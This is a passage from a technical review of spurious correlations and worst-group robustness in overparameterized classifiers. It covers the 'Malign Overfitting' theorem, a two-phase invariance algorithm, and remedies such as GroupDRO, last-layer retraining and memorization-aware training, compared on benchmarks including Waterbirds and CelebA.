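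Having enough parameters for stability does not make a classifier invariant. A classifier that recognizes a hospital's X-ray machine may keep its answer when the pixels change slightly and still fail at a new hospital. Von Berg and colleagues cite "Malign Overfitting" as a negative result about shifted data and say that their own theorem gives no explicit bounds for such data. They suggest that their result may help explain why large language models generalize well, but they do not apply the theorem in "Malign Overfitting" to those models.

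*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* identifies another way large models come to depend on spurious features. In its setup, the label depends only on the core feature, and the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature, as blue backgrounds are with boats. The test for dependence is to put an unrelated object, such as a truck, in front of the background and measure whether the output still follows the original label. Linear regression with enough data and no weight penalty learns no such dependence on average. Adding a weight penalty introduces it, because spreading the weight over two correlated features keeps the individual weights small.

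For random-feature models with many more parameters than examples, the paper proves that predictions match those of linear regression with a weight penalty, even if the developer adds none. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the network's activation function and on the ratio of dimensions to examples. Making the network wider does not remove it. In an experiment with 400 dimensions per feature, 2,000 examples and no explicit penalty, a network with the common tanh activation relied on the spurious feature, while one with a nearly linear activation hardly did. The relationship between the full input and the label never changes in this setting, so a fixed relationship is not enough to protect a large model from spurious features.

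### Larger pretrained models

Developers now often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they continue training it on their own data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models lose worst-group accuracy when fine-tuned. They fine-tuned image and text models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters on four datasets, and trained them to completion to expose any harm from overfitting.

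The effect of model size depended on the method and on class-balancing, which evens out the influence of the labels without using group information. With balancing and a suitable method, larger models generally did better. Worst-group accuracy improved by up to 12 points among models that interpolated and up to 40 points among models that did not. Otherwise, larger models did no better or did worse.

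On the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well past the size at which the models fitted their training data perfectly. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, accuracy fell slightly after that point. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the text model BERT did not fit its training data perfectly at any size, and larger versions were much more robust. LaBonte and colleagues say they do not know why the image datasets behave differently from CivilComments.

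The image results are good evidence that interpolating models need not fail on minority groups. They do not contradict the theorem in *Malign Overfitting*, which assumes that the learner knows nothing about the core and spurious directions beyond its training examples. Pretraining on a million other images may supply that knowledge. The best balancing methods on Waterbirds and CelebA also discarded some examples from the larger class, so the models did not have to fit all the data. The experiments do not separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of discarding examples.

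The method of balancing matters greatly. Sampling the smaller class more often, or giving its examples more weight in the loss, helped at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but with longer training worst-group accuracy collapsed to about the level without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the few minority examples they trained on repeatedly. On Waterbirds, discarding examples to balance the classes removed many of the already rare land birds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

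In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested much larger models without fine-tuning them. The 194 models match images with text and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides CelebA, the researchers used UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can mislead the model about the type of car. The first two columns of the table give rank correlations across all the models. The last column gives the average change in comparisons where only model size differed.

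| Measure | Correlation with parameter count | Correlation with amount of training data | Change with larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 |

The drop on UrbanCars is weak evidence that size does harm, because results improved in 12 of the matched comparisons and got worse in 13. It also doesn't test the theorem, because these models never trained on the labelled examples of either benchmark. Robustness was more clearly associated with the choice of training data. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size.

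## Learning invariance by giving up perfect fit

The theorem covers only rules that must fit every training example with a margin. Wald and colleagues show that invariance is attainable with an algorithm that is free of this constraint. The algorithm still works in the full high-dimensional space, but it imposes the invariance requirement in a second phase that adjusts only two numbers.

### The two-phase algorithm

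The algorithm first splits each environment's examples at random into two halves. In the first phase, it takes one half from each environment $e$ and averages the vectors $y_i x_i$, which gives one classifier per environment:

$$w_e = \mu_c + \theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{averaged noise}$$

The second phase combines them into $w = v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$ and uses the other, held-out half of the data to choose $v_1$ and $v_2$. The weights must satisfy a version of Equal Opportunity, in which the average score among positive held-out examples is the same in both environments. The larger of $|v_1|$ and $|v_2|$ must also be 1. Only two pairs of weights meet both conditions, and one is the negative of the other. The algorithm keeps the pair that gives the held-out examples higher scores in the direction of their true labels.

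With unlimited data the noise averages out, and the average score among positive examples in environment $e$ is

$$(v_1+v_2)\,r_c^2 + \theta_e\,(v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2)\,r_s^2$$

If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ, the two averages can be equal only when $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$. That is also the condition for the spurious parts of $w_1$ and $w_2$ to cancel. With $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, for example, the weights are −0.5 and 1, and the combination is

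$$-0.5\,(\mu_c+\mu_s) + (\mu_c+0.5\,\mu_s) = 0.5\,\mu_c$$

Half of the core direction remains and none of the spurious direction. The table gives the result for other values of $\theta_2$.

| θ₂ | v₁ (majority) | v₂ (minority) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 μ_c |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | μ_c |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 μ_c |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 μ_c |

The last row shows why the environments have to differ. As $\theta_2$ approaches 1, the subtraction removes more of the core signal, while the noise in the two averages stays about the same.

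The weights on the majority classifier also show where the perfect fit goes. Suppose there are 800 majority and 100 minority examples, so that the first phase averages 400 and 50 of them. At $\theta_2 = 0.5$, each of the 400 majority examples ends up with a coefficient of −0.5/400 = −0.00125 in $w$, and each of the 50 minority examples with 1/50 = 0.02. The proof that interpolation fails depends on every coefficient being clearly positive, because an example's own noise contributes roughly its coefficient to its score. Here that contribution is negative for the majority. When the signals are as weak as the theorem requires, it outweighs the core signal, and the classifier mislabels nearly all of the 400 majority examples that it averaged. It can still label nearly all new examples correctly. (Wald and colleagues do not work this case, but it follows from their formulas.)

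At $\theta_2 = 0$ the majority coefficients are zero. The classifier may still classify those examples correctly, but only through the core signal and with a margin far below the theorem's. The held-out half has no coefficients at any value of $\theta_2$. This matters when $\theta_2$ is clearly negative, because both weights are then positive and the classifier fits the half it averaged.

The second phase cannot make the environments look alike by fitting noise, as a large model trained with a penalty can. The held-out examples contain noise that was not in the first phase's training data, and two weights are too few to fit it.

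### What the guarantee requires

Proposition 2 in the paper turns this into a guarantee for finite samples. For any target robust error and any acceptable probability of failure, the two-phase algorithm reaches the target if four conditions hold:

- Each environment has enough examples.
- $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by more than 0.1.
- The core signal is strong enough relative to the noise.
- The spurious signal is strong enough too.

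The condition on the spurious signal is needed because the constraint can remove the difference between the environments only if the held-out data reveal it. The limit of 0.1 is for simplicity. The version in the appendix allows any gap, but a smaller gap requires stronger signals.

The size of the smaller environment determines how strong the signals must be, so collecting more majority data does not make up for a shortage of minority data. Adding dimensions does help if the typical length of a noise vector stays fixed, because the required squared signal then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. A problem can therefore have signals that are too weak for any interpolating rule but strong enough for the two-phase algorithm.

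Wald and colleagues do not find the proposition very surprising. It does not specify its constants, so a hospital could not use it to calculate how many X-rays to collect.

### The test on Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea outside the Gaussian model, on the Waterbirds dataset, which has 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. A fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 network converted each image into 512 numbers. They multiplied these by a random matrix and set negative results to zero, then trained a logistic regression on the resulting $d$ random features. Changing $d$ from 50 to 2,500 changed the degree of overparameterization without changing the images.

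Water birds were the positive class, so a false negative was a water bird classified as a land bird. The aim was to equalize the false negative rate between water and land backgrounds. The baseline was a single classifier trained with the MinDiff penalty at strength 0 or 5. The two-phase version trained one classifier on each background without a penalty, then learned two weights for combining them, with MinDiff at the same two strengths. Each experiment ran 25 times.

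The baseline began to interpolate at about $d = 1{,}000$, and the penalty narrowed its false negative gap on test images only below that point. In the two-phase version, the gap was 20% smaller on average with the penalty than without it, and this improvement did not depend on $d$.

The experiment omitted the algorithm's data split. Wald and colleagues used the whole training set in both phases because MinDiff already had few examples from which to estimate the false negative rates. They also replaced the averages with ordinary trained classifiers and the strict constraint with a penalty. The result therefore supports imposing invariance on a very small second model, but it does not test the held-out split. The penalty may have kept working partly because each first-phase classifier had seen only one background, so its scores on the other background resembled held-out scores. Wald and colleagues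 did not aim for the best possible results on Waterbirds, and they left a thorough comparison with other methods to later work.

### Subsampling, early stopping and last-layer retraining

Subsampling balances the groups by discarding majority examples, as Sagawa and colleagues did on CelebA. The classifier doesn't have to achieve a margin on discarded examples, so they add nothing to its spurious part. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto argued in 2022 that subsampling is minimax optimal for nonparametric classification, meaning that no other method can guarantee a substantially better worst case in that setting.

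The effect of balancing, however, depends on which groups are balanced. On Waterbirds, equal numbers for every combination of bird and background make the background useless as a predictor. Making the two environments of the linear model equal in size does not have this effect on the spurious feature. In the simulation from the previous section, with $\theta_2=0$, cutting the majority from 800 examples to 100 lowers the maximum-margin classifier's ratio of spurious to core term only from about 3.6 to 2, by the same idealized formula. That is still twice the level at which the robust error reaches one half. Wald and colleagues note that their theorem also covers balanced data if $\theta_2$ is close to zero and the spurious signal is strong enough.

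Early stopping and strong regularization keep all the data but prevent the model from fitting the hardest examples. This matters for GroupDRO because once a network has memorized its few minority examples, no group has a high training loss left to reduce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how the neural-network version of GroupDRO addressed this with strong weight decay and early stopping. GroupDRO needs a group label for every training and validation example.

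Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, is closer to the two-phase algorithm. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in 2022. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method assumes that the network has learned the core features but gives the spurious ones too much weight. The new last layer may fit the small set perfectly, but the spurious feature does not predict the label in that set. Only the small set needs group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues used one a quarter the size of the training data and, by Delzer and Bender's account, matched the best methods of the time. They recommended building the set from examples that the network had not trained on.

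### Using held-out predictions during training

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that spurious features do the most harm when the model can also memorize. They prove this for a linear model trained by ERM with a vanishing weight penalty. Each input has a core feature, a stronger spurious feature that agrees with the label more often than not, and noise specific to that example. At test time the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

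The trained classifier fits the training data perfectly with or without the noise. Without noise, it cannot memorize the examples in which the spurious feature is wrong, so it has to learn the core feature, and it then labels new examples correctly. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough spurious feature, it memorizes those examples instead and predicts the spurious attribute on almost every new input.

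In this model, a perfect fit is therefore harmless if a classifier can achieve it only through the core feature. This result of Bayat and colleagues is compatible with the theorem in *Malign Overfitting*, which concerns very high-dimensional noise, where memorization is always possible. Unlike the theorem, their result covers only ERM.

Their remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), first trains two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, and has each predict the labels of the half it did not train on. These networks readily learn the spurious feature, so their mistakes tend to fall on the examples that contradict it. While the main model trains, MAT adds the logarithm of the calibrated held-out probabilities to the model's scores.

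Suppose there are two classes and the held-out probability of the correct label is 0.9. A main model that has learned nothing and scores both classes equally then has a loss of only 0.11 on that example, so training on it changes the model little. If the held-out probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. To bring it down to 0.11, the model must score the correct class about 4.4 points higher than the other one. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

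In the setting of the theorem in *Malign Overfitting*, a classifier trained with the shifted loss would still fail to learn invariance if it interpolated the training data with a margin. But MAT also stops training when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the model's prediction for each training example depended on having trained on that example. This dependence was greater for minority examples under ERM, but lower overall and similar across groups under MAT.

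The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Logit Correction also shifts the model's scores, and AFR (automatic feature reweighting) retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly predicted examples. XRM infers the groups with the same kind of auxiliary networks as MAT, and GroupDRO then uses those groups.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
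|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| ERM | validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Logit Correction | validation | 90.5 | 88.1 | – | 70.3 |
| AFR | validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| MAT | validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| ERM | none | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| MAT | none | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

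With group labels for validation, MAT beats ERM on every dataset, by 43 points on CelebA. Logit Correction and AFR do better than MAT on Waterbirds. Without any group labels, MAT is 4 points behind XRM and barely ahead of ERM on CivilComments. MAT's robustness also comes with lower average accuracy, which on Waterbirds was 90.4% for MAT and 97.3% for ERM when both used group labels for validation. The figures for Logit Correction, AFR and XRM come from their original papers, so small differences may reflect other choices in training.

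### Which remedies hold up

Delzer and Bender compared five remedies under much harsher conditions. Most of their image datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. They applied the remedies to networks already trained by ERM. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine dataset versions, was 22% before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after GroupDRO. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones.

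Last-layer retraining had an avoidable handicap here. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images that the network had already seen. In most cases the network labelled all 32 of them correctly from the start, so there was almost no loss to learn from. The exception was Follicles, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, with 93 images per group. The network initially labelled only 81.6% of these correctly, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset. Because Follicles also had far more images per group, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier perfect fit.

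Last-layer retraining has worked well with more data. Wang and colleagues compared two otherwise matched ways of training a network with invariance penalties. The worst-group accuracies were 69.0% and 78.9% before retraining. Retraining raised both to between 90% and 91%, nearly eliminating the difference.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, still use a penalty during training, which discourages the classifier from relying on differences between backgrounds within a class and encourages it to use differences between classes on the same background. The penalty requires the label and background of every training example, and they combine it with a loss that focuses on the worst group. On the four image datasets in their main comparison, the combined method matched or beat every other method in worst-group accuracy,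 but it led the next best by at most about one point.

Their comparison also shows how much the ranking depends on the dataset. PDE, which starts with a small training set and gradually expands it, came second on Waterbirds with 90.3% but scored 78.1% on MetaShift, below ERM's 82.6%. Results for the same method also vary between papers. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.6% in Park and colleagues' table and 86.5% in Bayat and colleagues', a difference larger than most reported improvements from new methods.

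Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop, was the most successful method in Delzer and Bender's study, at 63% on average. It needs no group labels. The method alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in the experiments it was a model trained on balanced data, so this method had information that the others lacked.

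Group labels are hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts of them influenced the network. It worked reliably only when the spurious feature was as simple as background brightness. For hair colour in CelebA, where the spurious feature was gender, they could not obtain usable labels. Even with true labels, they could not reliably choose between models, because two validation images per minority group were too few to tell which model would do well on new data.
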